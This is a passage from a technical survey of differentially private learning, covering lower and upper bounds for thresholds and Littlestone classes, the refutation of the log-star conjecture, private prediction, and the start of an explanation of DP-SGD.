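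A later proof, in *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'* (2024), also uses a Ramsey theorem to reduce the problem to learners that depend only on order. It then replaces the binary search with a proof that such a learner could solve the interior point problem, so the lower bound by Bun and colleagues applies.

In the binary search, the attacker recovers a patient's reading, while the labels are the same in every dataset. This fits with a proof by Beimel and colleagues that when a learner protects only the labels, the VC dimension again determines how many examples it needs, up to constants. For thresholds, that number therefore does not depend on N.

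### How small δ has to be

The proof by Alon and colleagues requires δ to be at most about 1/(n² log n), because the binary search runs the learner so many times. For n = 10,000, that limit is less than 10^(−9). A learner with δ = 10^(−6) follows the usual advice to keep δ well below 1/n, but the theorem does not cover it.

In October 2026, Dharangutte and Sanyal extended the lower bound to every δ up to c/n, for some constant c. They also start from Ramsey's theorem and move a single record, but they compare the possible positions in pairs instead of searching for the right one. For any two positions x < y, the learner trained with the record at x has a higher probability of labeling y as 1 than the learner trained with the record at y has of labeling x as 1, by at least a constant divided by n. They use Hilbert's inequality to show that a private learner can maintain such differences among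 at most e^(O(n)) positions. The proof needs only one run of the learner, so δ does not grow.

No further extension is possible, except in the value of c. Canonne's example of an algorithm that publishes a random fraction δ of the records shows why. If δ = 200/n, a learner can train on about 200 randomly chosen records without adding noise. That is more than enough to learn a threshold with 5% error, whatever N is.

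### Infinitely many points

A private learner for thresholds on infinitely many points would also work on any finite number of them, with the same number of examples, n. But the lower bound grows with log* N, which eventually exceeds any fixed number, so no private algorithm can learn thresholds on all the whole numbers, or on all the real numbers between 0 and 1, however many examples it receives. Alon and colleagues extend this result to every class with infinite Littlestone dimension.

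Bun and colleagues proved that no differentially private algorithm can perform the even simpler task of reliably returning a number at least as large as the smallest of n given whole numbers.

Rounding the readings to a finite grid makes N finite, but if most patients have readings in the same grid cell as the true cut-off, it erases the differences the learner needs. Rounding works when few readings are that close to the cut-off. Alon and colleagues mention a similar exception for half-spaces, which a private algorithm can learn if the examples are far enough from the boundary.

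### The cost for 64-bit data

For the 2^64 values of a 64-bit number, log* N is only 4, so the lower bound has almost no practical effect. In Dharangutte and Sanyal's version, a learner with n examples must satisfy log* N ≤ 18n + C for some positive constant C, which is true even for n = 1 when log* N = 4.

For 64-bit numbers, the constants in the upper bounds matter much more than log* N. With ε = 1, β = 0.05 and δ = 10^(−6), Bun and colleagues' explicit guarantee for their recursive algorithm requires tens of millions of records to find an interior point. The exponential mechanism needs only 190, even under pure privacy. It scores each possible point by the number of records below it or above it, whichever is smaller, counting records at the point itself on both sides. The median then scores at least n/2 and every point outside the range of the data scores zero, so (4/ε) ln(N/β) records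 are enough. Under these guarantees, the recursive algorithm would need fewer records than the exponential mechanism only if each record were tens of millions of bits long.

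## Which classes can be learned privately, and with how many examples?

The lower bound from the previous section shows that if a class contains arbitrarily long lists of thresholds, no learner can learn it under approximate differential privacy, however many examples it receives. Alon, Bun and colleagues (2022), in *Private and Online Learnability are Equivalent*, proved that every other class of two-label rules has a private learner. These learnable classes are exactly the ones with a finite Littlestone dimension L, so a class can be learned with approximate privacy whenever it can be learned in the online game against an adversary, and only then.

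A class can have infinitely many rules and still have a finite L. For example, L is finite for rules that test whether a point satisfies a polynomial equation of bounded degree, such as whether it lies on a given circle. If the rules test inequalities instead, such as whether the point lies inside the circle, L can be infinite while the VC dimension v stays finite. L is infinite for half-spaces over the real numbers, so they have no private learner.

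### Why a large Littlestone dimension implies thresholds

A class contains k thresholds if it has rules h₁, …, h_k and there are points x₁, …, x_k such that h_i gives x_j the label 1 exactly when i ≤ j. The k rules behave like thresholds on those points, whatever they do elsewhere. A theorem by Saharon Shelah in model theory, a branch of logic, implies that every class with Littlestone dimension L contains at least ⌊log₂ L⌋ thresholds. The theorem's relevance to learning became clear only in 2018, when Chase and Freitag noticed that the Littlestone dimension is the same as a quantity Shelah had used.

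The proof starts from the adversary's L-level tree of questions in the online game, where each node is a point and each branch is a label. The proof also needs a Ramsey theorem for trees, which Hatami and Lalov (2026), in *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual*, state as follows: if each node of a complete tree with p + q − 1 levels is red or blue, the tree contains either a red complete tree with p levels or a blue one with q levels. A simple version of the argument then runs like this:

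1. Pick any rule h from the class and colour each node by the label that h gives its point. By the Ramsey theorem, a complete tree about half as deep has only one colour. Suppose h gives all its points the label 0.
2. Let x be the point at the top of this smaller tree. Keep only the rules that give x the label 1, and only the part of the tree below that branch.
3. Now h gives the label 0 to x and to every remaining point, while every remaining rule gives x the label 1.
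4. Repeat with a rule from those that remain. Each round halves the depth, so there are about log₂ L rounds.

Among the rounds with the more common colour, the chosen rules behave like thresholds on the chosen points. This gives at least (log₂ L)/2 thresholds, and a more careful argument gives the full log₂ L.

A private learner for the class must also be able to learn the thresholds inside it. For L = 64, the theorem guarantees only six thresholds. But log*(log₂ L) is just one less than log* L, so Alon and colleagues concluded that learning any class privately requires on the order of log* L examples.

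Conversely, if a class contains k thresholds, the adversary can force about log₂ k mistakes by playing the binary search game on them. So L is finite exactly when there is a limit on the number of thresholds in the class.

This link can fail when rules leave some points unlabeled and the data never include those points. *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'* describes a class of such rules that contains only a bounded number of thresholds but has no private learner. A finite L is still necessary for these classes, but the paper leaves open whether it is sufficient.

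### Learners that often give the same answer

In *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) looked for a learner that often returns the same rule, to show that a finite L is sufficient for ordinary classes. They call a learner globally stable if, for a given distribution of examples, it outputs one particular rule with probability at least η on a fresh random sample. The whole sample changes here, whereas differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record. The usual non-private threshold learner is not globally stable, because if patients' readings are spread over 2^64 possible values, two samples will almost never have the same highest reading with the first label.

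If the learner always returns a rule that fits its sample, any rule it outputs often must be accurate. A rule with error α fits n random examples with probability (1 − α)^n, so the learner cannot output it more often than that. A rule that the learner outputs with probability η therefore has error at most ln(1/η)/n. For example, a rule that it outputs 1% of the time from samples of 100 examples has error at most 4.6%.

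Bun and colleagues build a globally stable learner from an online learner that makes at most L mistakes. In a simplified version, they run the online learner on a random sample and count its mistakes. The count is between 0 and L, so at least one value has a probability of 1/(L + 1) or more. What they do next depends on that value:

- **If the learner often makes L mistakes,** it often outputs the true rule. After L mistakes it must have found that rule, because otherwise another example could force one mistake too many.
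- **If it often makes L − 1 mistakes,** they run it on two separate samples. If the two resulting rules often match, some rule is frequent. If not, they pick a point where the rules disagree and guess its label by tossing a coin. They then give this example to the run whose rule disagrees with the guess, which forces its last mistake. Half the time the guess is correct, and that run now outputs the true rule.
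- **If it usually makes fewer mistakes,** they arrange many runs in a knockout tournament, with a guessed label at every match. The method may need as many as 2^L correct guesses.

The tournament makes the stability η extremely small. In the full proof it is 2^(−(2^(L+2) + 1))/(L + 1), which for L = 3 is about one in 34 billion. But any positive η is enough for a private learner:

1. The learner splits the data into somewhat more than 1/η batches and runs the globally stable learner on each. Changing one record changes at most one rule in the resulting list.
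2. It counts how often each rule appears, adds noise to the counts, and keeps only the rules with high noisy counts. At most 2/η rules remain, almost certainly including the frequent, accurate one.
3. It uses the exponential mechanism on fresh examples to pick an accurate rule from this short list.

The total number of examples is finite but doubly exponential in L. For L = 3 and 10% error, the proof requires more than 10^25 examples. An earlier version of the paper gave a singly exponential bound, but the argument contained an error.

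The equivalence also implies that any class with a weak private learner has a strong one. Suppose a class has a learner that only just meets the conditions of the 2019 lower bound for thresholds, with ε = 0.1 and an error of at most 1/16. Then L is finite, so the class also has private learners for every smaller α, β, ε and δ. These need C·log(1/(βδ))/(αε) examples, where C depends only on the class. The proof does not convert the weak learner into the strong one directly, and Alon and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can.

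### From a double exponential to L log L

Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient proper PAC learning with approximate differential privacy*, reduced the number of examples to about L^6/(εα²), up to logarithmic factors. The earlier method narrows the candidate rules to one, and each step multiplies the number of examples needed. Ghazi and colleagues showed that the learner can stop much sooner.

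Their method uses an idea from Littlestone's optimal online learner. To label a point, this learner splits its set of candidate rules into those that label the point 0 and those that label it 1, then predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The other group always has a smaller dimension than the whole set.

Suppose the private learner splits its data into batches, and each batch leaves a set of candidates with the same Littlestone dimension. If two sets predict different labels for some point, fixing either label for that point reduces the dimension of the candidates they share. If the batches agree on a prediction rule, the learner can publish it privately. Otherwise, it keeps only the shared candidates, which it can do at most L times. To make this work, Ghazi and colleagues first divide each set into smaller "irreducible" sets, whose dimension doesn't fall when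 the learner fixes the predicted labels of a limited number of points.

Their learner is also proper, unlike the one from 2020. Combined with earlier work by Bousquet and colleagues, this lets one privately publish estimates of every rule's error at once, for exactly the classes with finite L. The number of records needed is polynomial in L and in the dual Littlestone dimension, which is the Littlestone dimension after swapping the roles of points and rules. Hatami and Lalov proved in November 2026 that the dual dimension is at most exponential in L, improving on the previous doubly exponential bound.

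*Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) lowered the number of examples sufficient for learning by a factor of L/α, to about L^5·log(1/δ)/(εα). Part of the reduction comes from searching privately for the first stage at which the batches agree, instead of incurring the full privacy loss at all L stages.

In October 2026, Moran and Yan proved that

n = O((L·log(L/(αεδ)) + log(1/β))/(αε))

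examples are enough in the realizable case. With the other parameters fixed, this is O(L log L). For L = 64, L^6 is about 69 billion, L^5 about 1.1 billion, and L log₂ L only 384, although the bounds also contain constants that this comparison ignores. A smaller failure probability β costs little because log(1/β) is added rather than multiplied by L. In the agnostic case, a known conversion adds about v/α² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

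No bound that depends only on L can be much lower. Some classes have v = L and so need on the order of L examples even without privacy. In *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) found classes that need on the order of L log L examples to be learned privately.

### Choosing from a list that depends on the data

The exponential mechanism needs a fixed, finite list of rules, so it cannot run directly on an infinite class. Moran and Yan's structural exponential mechanism builds its list from the sample. A candidate rule may therefore be on the list only because of one patient's record, and without that record its probability of being chosen drops to zero. This violates pure privacy, but it is compatible with approximate privacy if all such candidates together have a probability of at most δ.

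The mechanism keeps this probability low by giving each candidate h a rank ρ(h), which is a whole number, as well as a score q(h), such as the number of examples it labels correctly. It then picks h with probability proportional to

exp((ε/2)·[q(h) + λρ(h)]), where λ = 1 + (2/ε) ln(8B/δ).

Each vanishing candidate must have a substitute on the neighbouring dataset's list, with a higher rank and a score that differs by at most one. The bonus λ ensures that if the ranks differ by t, the vanishing candidate has at most (δ/(8B))^t times the weight of its substitute. For each t, at most B^t vanishing candidates can share a substitute, so the combined weight of all vanishing candidates is less than δ/4 of the total weight on the neighbouring list. The two lists have similar total weights, so the probability of picking any vanishing candidate is at most δ/2.

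Linear subspaces are an example. Each rule in this class labels a vector 1 if it lies in a particular subspace of dimension at most L, such as a line or plane through the origin, and 0 otherwise. The class has VC dimension L and Littlestone dimension L. The learner keeps only the examples labeled 1, and its candidates are all the subspaces of dimension at most L spanned by some of them. A candidate's score is the number of these examples it contains. Its rank is its codimension, the dimension of the whole space minus that of the subspace, so smaller subspaces get a larger bonus.

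Suppose each example is a labeled vector of three numbers. A hundred examples with label 1 lie on one line through the origin, and one more lies off it. The plane through the line and the extra example contains all 101. If we delete the extra example, the plane vanishes from the list, because the other examples span only the line. The line is the plane's substitute. It contains one example fewer, and its rank is one higher. No other vanishing candidate shares this substitute, so B = 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), the bonus λ is 32.8, and the plane has e^((1 − 32.8)/2) ≈ 1.25 × 10^(−7) times the weight of the line, or about δ/8. The mechanism therefore almost never publishes the plane.

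If a hundred examples lay in the plane but off the line, the plane's higher score would easily outweigh the line's bonus. Deleting any one of those examples would leave the plane on the list, because the others would still span it.

All the candidates lie inside the true subspace, so the learner never gives label 1 to a point that should have label 0. It only has to avoid missing too many points with label 1. For this class, Moran and Yan's learner needs O((L·log(1/(αεδ)) + log(1/β))/(αε)) examples, which avoids the extra log L and doesn't depend on how many coordinates the vectors have. Earlier private algorithms needed on the order of L² examples.

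One example is the class of subspaces of dimension at most 5 among vectors of 1,000 bits, with arithmetic modulo 2. For α = 0.1, β = 0.05, ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), about 5,250 examples are enough for the structural mechanism to keep mistakes on the sample below 10%. The ordinary exponential mechanism, choosing from all such subspaces, would need about 69,000. If the coordinates are real numbers, the ordinary mechanism cannot run because there are infinitely many subspaces, but 5,250 examples are still enough for the structural mechanism.

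### Rank in a general class

Most classes have no geometric dimension to use as a rank, so Moran and Yan define a rule's rank as the Littlestone dimension that remains in the class after fixing the rule's labels on a small set of points. Point functions on infinitely many points have Littlestone dimension L = 1. The rule that labels everything 0 has rank 1, because fixing a 0 at any one point still leaves infinitely many point functions. A point function has rank 0, because fixing its label at the one point it labels 1 leaves only that function.

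With ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), the mechanism is therefore more likely to output the all-zero rule until some point has appeared with label 1 about 37 times. The learner is improper because it can output the all-zero rule, which is not a point function.

In a general class, B can be as large as 4(L + 1), so the bonus for each unit of rank contains a term of order log L. Because ranks run from 0 to L, this bonus is one source of the factor L log L. The number of candidates is another source. The learner keeps that number small by going through the possible rules from highest rank to lowest and skipping any that a higher-ranked candidate can replace.

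The new bound is most useful when L is much smaller than the logarithm of the number of rules, or when there are infinitely many rules. It doesn't help with thresholds on 2^64 points, where L is 64 and the natural logarithm of the number of rules is only about 44. With the constants in Moran and Yan's proof, keeping mistakes on the sample below 10% would take tens of thousands of examples, compared with 947 for the ordinary exponential mechanism.

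### Computing time

Sample complexity doesn't measure computing time, so none of these bounds implies that an efficient algorithm exists. For instance, the learner by Ghazi and colleagues has to compute the Littlestone dimension of many subsets of the class, which computer scientists believe is hard in general.

Bun, Cohen and Desai (2024), in *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning*, showed that under strong but plausible cryptographic assumptions, no general method can turn every efficient online learner into an efficient private one. They start with thresholds and encrypt the points so that a learner can tell which of two points is larger but can't read their values. A non-private learner can output the largest example with the first label. An efficient private learner fails because it can only compare a new point with the points in its sample, so accurate predictions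 would depend too heavily on individual records.

Order alone is not enough for an efficient online learner either, because binary search requires roughly locating the middle. Bun and colleagues therefore let the encryption also reveal, for three points in order, whether the gap between the first two is smaller than the gap between the last two on a coarse logarithmic scale. This extra information makes an efficient online learner possible, but still not an efficient private one. In 2020, Bun had found a class that has an efficient private learner but no efficient online learner, also under cryptographic assumptions. So the equivalence between private and online learning does not hold for efficient algorithms in either direction.

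## How large can the gap be when non-private learning is easy?

Thresholds have VC dimension v = 1, and the number of examples needed to learn them privately grows only like log* L, where L is the Littlestone dimension. The general upper bound of O(L log L) is much larger. Until late 2026, nobody knew whether any class with a small v needed close to that many examples.

Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) put this question to the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in *Invited Open Problem*. They point out that every class on a real computer is finite, so a private learner needs at most about log|H| examples, where |H| is the number of rules. Online learners sometimes must make log|H| mistakes even when v is tiny, as with thresholds, but there was no evidence that private learners ever need that many examples when v is small. Stemmer and Tsfadia call the precise version of the question the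 log-star conjecture. It asks whether some polynomial in v and log* L is always enough examples. Since log* L is at most 4 for every L below 2^65536, a positive answer would have made the Littlestone dimension almost irrelevant in practice.

### Classes with VC dimension 1

The best evidence for the conjecture comes from *An Õptimal Differentially Private Learner for Concept Classes with VC Dimension 1* (Yan, 2025), which proves that every class with v = 1 has a private learner that needs log* L/(αε) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds for these classes grew either as L^5 or as log* of the number of points, which can be arbitrarily larger than L.

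The proof relies on Shai Ben-David's observation that, after swapping the two labels at some points if necessary, the points of any class with v = 1 form a tree, and each rule gives the label 1 to the points on one path down from the root and 0 to all the others. The tree is a single long branch for thresholds, while for point functions it has many branches, each one point long.

Suppose the tree has seven points. Points x₁, x₂ and x₃ are directly below the root, x₄ and x₅ are below x₁, and x₆ and x₇ are below x₅. The true rule gives the label 1 to x₁, x₅ and x₇. The private learner then works as follows:

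1. It splits the data into groups, about log* L of them. The examples in each group force the label 1 on some part of the true path. One group might force it only on x₁, and another on x₁, x₅ and x₇.
2. It records how far down the tree each group reaches, here levels 1 and 3, and privately finds a number near the median, say 2. The tree has at most about 2^(L+1) levels, so the interior point algorithm for thresholds can do this with about log* L groups.
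3. It looks at the points on level 2, which are x₄ and x₅. No group can force the label 1 on x₄, because x₄ is not on the true path. About half the groups force it on x₅, so the learner can select x₅ privately, much as it would select a point function.
4. It outputs the rule that gives the label 1 to x₅ and everything above it. This rule lies between the rule from a group that stopped higher up and the rule from a group that went further down. If the groups are large enough, both of those are accurate, so the rule between them is too.

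A proper learner needs about 1/(α^2.5 ε) more examples, which does not depend on L.

### Costs add across independent parts

Suppose a laboratory runs v different blood tests, each example is the result of one test, and a rule sets a separate cut-off for each test. The VC dimension, v, and the Littlestone dimension, L, both add up over the tests. In October 2026, Dharangutte and Sanyal proved that the number of examples a private learner needs also adds up, to about v·log*(L/v). This was not obvious, and earlier lower bounds gave only v + log* L for this class.

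They compared this class with another that has the same v and L. In the second class, a rule either sets one cut-off on a single long scale or labels v separate points in any way, but never both. Learning it privately takes only about v + log* L examples. When v is close to log* L, the first class needs roughly the square of the number of examples the second needs. So no formula that uses only v and L can give the private sample complexity, even up to logarithmic factors.

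For each test, the proof starts with a collection of datasets that are too small for a private learner to learn that test alone. Dharangutte and Sanyal show that there is a way to choose randomly among these datasets so that every private learner mislabels a fixed fraction of the examples, on average. They then combine one dataset from each test into a larger dataset. If the data for all the other tests is held fixed, a private learner for the whole class is also a private learner for the remaining test, so it mislabels that same fraction of the remaining test's examples, on average. Across all the tests, this adds up to more mistakes than an accurate learner could make.

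The same argument applies to any class that contains several smaller learning problems on separate sets of points, provided that a single rule can combine any solutions to those problems. Dharangutte and Sanyal call this independent class packing. Several geometric classes contain many independent thresholds:

- **Boxes:** start at one corner of a grid and follow a line of points along each axis. A box can extend any distance along each axis independently.
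- **Half-spaces:** the same lines work, because a flat boundary can cross each axis at any chosen place.
- **Unions of k intervals:** divide the points into k blocks and keep the first part of each block.
- **Convex polygons with k sides:** place the points on a parabola and divide them into k blocks. A straight line through the parabola cuts off exactly the points between its two crossings, so each side of the polygon can remove the end of one block.

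The table shows how the number of examples grows when the accuracy and privacy parameters are fixed. Boxes and half-spaces have p coordinates with N possible values each, intervals lie on N points, and polygons lie on an N × N grid. The upper bounds omit logarithmic factors.

| Class | Without privacy | Private lower bound | Private upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | p | p log* N | p log* N |
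| Unions of k intervals | k | k log*(N/k) | k log* N |
| Half-spaces | p | p log* N | p^2.5 log* N |
| Convex polygons with k sides | k | k log*(√N/k) | k log N |

For boxes over ten 64-bit measurements, p log* N is 40, or four times p. The constants in these bounds could easily matter more than that factor of four. The lower bounds apply only when ε is at most 0.1 and the target error α is at most about one in 800,000, though they do hold for improper learners.

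Packing other classes can give stronger bounds. For example, each block of three coordinates in a vector can hold a copy of the class of lines in a plane, and each copy adds about log(1/δ) to the number of examples needed. Learning linear subspaces of dimension at most L therefore takes on the order of L·log(1/δ) examples if the coordinates have enough possible values, which matches the learner by Moran and Yan up to constants. But subspaces have v = L, so they do not test the conjecture. Packing thresholds, or any other classes with v = 1, cannot give a lower bound much above v·log*(L/v), which the conjecture allows.

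### A better learner for half-spaces

The upper bound for half-spaces in the table is also from October 2026. The best earlier bound with the same dependence on N, from *Differentially Private Quasi-Concave Optimization*, was about p^5.5 log* N. *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (Karni and Tsfadia, 2026) reduced it to p^2.5 log* N, which is about 1,000 times smaller for ten coordinates. The paper also gives a bound of p^2.5 + p^1.5·2^(log* N), which can be smaller when N is moderate.

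A half-space is defined by p weights and a cut-off, and each labeled example is a linear constraint on these numbers. The private learners choose the numbers one at a time, but each choice is only approximately right and may make it impossible to satisfy all the constraints. For example, z₁ = z₂ = 0 satisfies both z₂ ≥ z₁ and z₂ ≤ −z₁. If the learner fixes z₁ = 1, then z₂ = 1 and z₂ = −1 each satisfy one constraint, while z₂ = 0 satisfies neither. The number of satisfied constraints therefore drops and then rises again as z₂ increases from −1 to 1, and the private search for a good value works only if there is no such dip.

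The earlier method avoided the dip by using a smoothed measure of quality. Converting that measure back to the number of satisfied examples can multiply the error by p + 1, so each choice had to be much more precise. Karni and Tsfadia change the labels instead. After each choice, they pick a half-space that is consistent with the numbers chosen so far and agrees with nearly all the current labels, then use it to label the next batch of examples. Some half-space then fits the new batch perfectly, so the search works with the original measure of quality. Their result is still a factor of about p^1.5 above Dharangutte and Sanyal's lower bound.

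### The conjecture is false at VC dimension 2

In November 2026, Stemmer and Tsfadia refuted the log-star conjecture. For every L ≥ 4, they constructed a finite class with v = 2 and Littlestone dimension L that takes Ω(L log L) examples to learn privately. The bound holds in the realizable case, for both proper and improper learners, with ε = 1, δ = n^(−1.1) and α = β = 1/10. If δ = 1/n, the same proof gives a weaker bound of more than (L − 2)/4 examples, which is Ω(L).

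This rules out even a bound polynomial in v and log L, and shows that Moran and Yan's O(L log L) learner is optimal up to a constant factor among classes with v = 2. The worst case therefore rises from about log* L at v = 1 to L log L at v = 2. Stemmer and Tsfadia obtained their first constructions and proofs through long exchanges with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then simplified them.

### Lines on a sequence of sheets

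The construction starts with a secret straight line in a plane. Points on the line have the label 1, as in Feldman and Xiao's class of lines, for which v and L are both 2.

A second sheet has the same line, shifted up by a secret amount. Each example on this sheet contains a point and a claimed shift, and its label is 1 only if the point is on the second line and the claim is correct. Suppose (1, 4) on the first sheet has label 1, and so does (3, 11) on the second sheet with a claimed shift of 3. Then the shift is 3, so (3, 8) is on the first line. The points (1, 4) and (3, 8) determine the first line, y = 2x + 2, and shifting it up by 3 gives the second, y = 2x + 5.

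With a longer sequence of sheets, each line is a shifted copy of the previous one, and each example lists all the shifts up to its own sheet. The VC dimension remains 2 because, given any three examples with label 1, the one on the highest sheet and either of the others determine the label of the third. But L grows with the number of sheets, because the first few lines give no information about the next shift, so an online adversary can use each new sheet to force another mistake.

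This version is still easy to learn privately. Every example with label 1 contains the shifts needed to move its point back to the first sheet, so the learner only has to find one line there.

To remove this shortcut, Stemmer and Tsfadia hide the sequence. They start with a very large public collection of sheets, each named by a set of words. For illustration, a sheet named c_t would contain cat, cot, cut and every other three-letter string with those two letters in place. They then secretly pick a random nested sequence of m = L − 2 sheets from the collection, F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ … ⊂ F_m. All the informative examples come from these sheets. An example from a sheet lets the learner move its point to any sheet inside that one, but the learner is not told which of the many smaller sheets are in the sequence, so it no longer has a known first sheet on which to collect all the points.

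Without privacy, 106 examples are still enough for α = β = 0.1, however large L is. The sample always contains two examples with label 1 that determine the labels of all the others, and the bound follows from counting the possible pairs. With L = 1,002, ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), a private learner needs more than 8,400 examples by Stemmer and Tsfadia's inequality, so the data ratio is at least 79.

### Why privacy makes the hidden sequence hard

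The proof first considers the simpler task of outputting any word on the largest sheet, F_m, given the names of the sheets in the sample. Without privacy, one informative example is enough, because the sheets are nested and every word on any sheet in the sample is therefore also on F_m.

A private algorithm has trouble because each word depends on a small number of examples:

1. Every word on F_m first appears at one particular level j, meaning that it is on F_j but not on F_(j−1).
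2. Replace all the examples from level j with blanks, and suppose the algorithm even knows every other sheet in the sequence. There are still r = (m + 1)⁴ equally likely sheets that could fill the gap, and no two of them add the same word. Whatever word the algorithm outputs, the probability that it first appears at level j is at most 1/r.
3. Now restore the missing examples. Half of all examples are blank anyway and the rest are spread evenly over m levels, so on average there are only n/(2m) of them. By group privacy with ε = 1, each restored example can multiply the probability by at most e, and there is also an added term that depends on δ.
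4. Add up the probabilities for all m levels. If n is at most m/4, each level has an average of at most one eighth of an example. With δ = 1/n, the total probability of finding a word on F_m is then below 0.68.

With an accurate private learner, one could find such a word with probability at least 0.8, so n must be greater than m/4. When δ = n^(−1.1), the added term is much smaller, so the examples at each level have to raise the probability by a factor that grows as a power of m. This takes on the order of log m examples per level and m log m in total.

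If δ stays fixed while L grows, the lower bound stops growing once it reaches the order of 1/δ. This is because, as with thresholds, publishing a random fraction δ of the records would be enough for any L once n is a little over 106/δ.

### From an accurate predictor to a word

The remaining step is to show that an accurate predictor for the lines can be used to find a word on F_m. Suppose an analyst who has only the sheet names invents the secret lines, uses them to turn each name into a labeled example, and runs the private learner on these examples. Changing one name changes only one example, so the procedure is still private.

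For each sheet D in the collection, the analyst also chooses a secret number at random, called D's key. D's key affects the line on another sheet only if the two sheets have no word in common. For each D and each possible key, the analyst measures how accurate the predictor would be on each sheet if that key were the real one. If the real key gives the highest accuracy on any sheet, the analyst discards D.

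Suppose D has no word in common with F_m. Changing its key changes the lines on every sheet in the hidden sequence, and the predictor has no information about the new lines. The predictor is accurate on at least one of these sheets with the real key, but with any other key it does about as well as guessing. The analyst therefore almost certainly discards D.

The key of F_m has no effect on any training example, so the predictor contains no information about it. The real key therefore looks like all the others, and F_m remains on the analyst's list of sheets with a probability of more than 99%. The sheets left on the list all share at least one word with F_m.

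The analyst does not know which surviving sheet is F_m, but can still build one of F_m's words letter by letter. In each position, the analyst uses a letter that some surviving sheet requires, or any letter if none does. If F_m requires an "a" in some position, no surviving sheet can require a different letter there, because every surviving sheet shares a word with F_m. The finished word therefore meets all of F_m's requirements.

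### How the cost depends on the number of rules

This construction needs an extremely large class. Even for L = 4, there are 2 × 81^81 sheets, a number with 155 digits, and the number grows as a tower of exponentials as L increases. As a function of the number of rules, the lower bound of L log L therefore grows only slightly faster than log*|H|.

Stemmer and Tsfadia therefore give a second family of classes, also with v = 2, for which private learning takes Ω(log log log|H|) examples at the same privacy and accuracy parameters. In these classes, a rule is a single word on the smallest hidden sheet, an example is a possible largest sheet, and the label records whether that sheet contains the word. This construction avoids the long lists of secret values that make the first class so large.

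The triple logarithm eventually exceeds every fixed power of log*|H|, so the theorem rules out a general bound that is polynomial in v and log*|H|. But the triple logarithm is small for any class a computer could use. A billion 16-bit parameters have 2^(1.6×10^10) possible settings. For a class with that many rules, log₂|H| is 16 billion, but the triple logarithm is only about 5. The theorem does not guarantee even 5, because its bound holds only up to a constant factor and for sufficiently large classes. The second construction has more than 2^(2^324) rules even with only three sheets in the hidden sequence.

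For finite classes with v = 2, the number of examples that private learning needs in the worst case is somewhere between log log log|H| and log|H|. Nissim and colleagues' original question is still open in this form. No one has found a class with a small VC dimension for which approximate privacy requires log|H| examples, or even log log|H|.

### Releasing predictions instead of the model

All these lower bounds assume that the learner publishes a rule that anyone can apply to any point. In 2018, Dwork and Feldman proposed a weaker requirement called private prediction. The hospital keeps its classifier secret and only answers queries from other clinics, and its answers must be differentially private. Lyu notes that private prediction avoids the lower bound based on the Littlestone dimension.

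*Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) compares the number of labeled examples needed for different kinds of queries. The table shows how this number depends on v and the number of queries T, omitting some logarithmic factors.

| Queries | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| One query | v |
| T queries, chosen in any way | v√T |
| T queries, all known before the first answer | v log T |
| Any number of queries from the same distribution as the data | v^1.5 |
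| T queries, fixed in advance but revealed one at a time | v^3.5 log^3.5 T |
| T queries that may depend on earlier answers, for half-spaces with p coordinates | p^5.5 log T |

To answer one query, private prediction needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to constants. For unlimited queries about typical patients, the number of examples needed grows only as v^1.5 and does not depend on L. Private prediction therefore needs few examples for Stemmer and Tsfadia's classes, which have v = 2, and for half-spaces over the real numbers, which have no private learner at all.

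The basic method splits the data into blocks of about v examples and trains a non-private rule on each. To answer a query, the algorithm has the rules vote on the label and adds noise to the count. A lopsided vote uses almost none of the privacy budget, because one person's record could hardly have changed the result, so only close votes use much of it.

Yan found a way to limit the number of close votes. When a vote is close, the algorithm picks the label by tossing a coin, and from then on uses only rules that agree with that label. A wrong guess does little harm, because a close vote means that some accurate rules give each label. By Sauer's lemma, a standard result, the class can label T fixed queries in at most about T^v ways, and each coin toss has at least a one-half chance of eliminating half or more of the labelings that remain. For v = 2 and a million queries, about 40 halvings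 leave a single labeling, after which all the remaining rules agree on every later query, so there should be no more than about 80 close votes on average.

This bound grows more slowly with T, but the powers of v and log T are large. With v = 2 and constants ignored, v^3.5 log^3.5 T becomes smaller than v√T only after hundreds of billions of queries. The method also requires the queries to be fixed in advance, whereas a clinic could choose each query after seeing the previous answers. Yan uses the geometry of half-spaces to handle such queries for that class. Each close vote reduces the dimension of the set of remaining half-spaces by at least one, so at most p + 1 close votes can occur. For other classes, the best general bound for such queries is still v√T.

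## Why does private training need more data as the number of parameters grows?

Training a model usually means adjusting its p parameters until a loss function is small on average. For a broad family of such problems, the number of examples needed does not depend on p without privacy, but must grow in proportion to √p under approximate differential privacy. The extra examples make up for the noise that private training adds to every parameter, and in the worst case every private algorithm needs them.

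The theorems assume that the loss is convex and Lipschitz. A convex loss has no valleys other than the lowest one, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck. A Lipschitz loss, in suitable units, changes by at most r when the parameters move by a distance r. Logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum of measurements, has a convex and Lipschitz loss if the measurements are bounded. The theorems also assume that the parameters lie within distance 1 of a known starting point. A learner that ignores the data and returns the starting point then has an excess risk of at most 1, so a target α is useful only if it is well below 1. The theorems do not directly cover language models, whose loss is not convex. However, private training of language models uses the same algorithm.

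### DP-SGD

Stochastic gradient descent repeatedly picks a few random examples and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on them. The private version, DP-SGD, limits the influence of each example and hides what remains with noise. Each step has five parts:

1. Sample a random batch of m training examples.
2. For each example in the batch, compute the gradient, a vector of p numbers that give how fast the loss on that example rises as each parameter increases. If the vector is longer than a limit C, clip it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
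3. Average the clipped gradients. Changing one example in the batch can now move the average by at most 2C/m.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the p coordinates of the average.
5. Move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction to the result. If they leave the allowed domain, return them to the nearest point in it.

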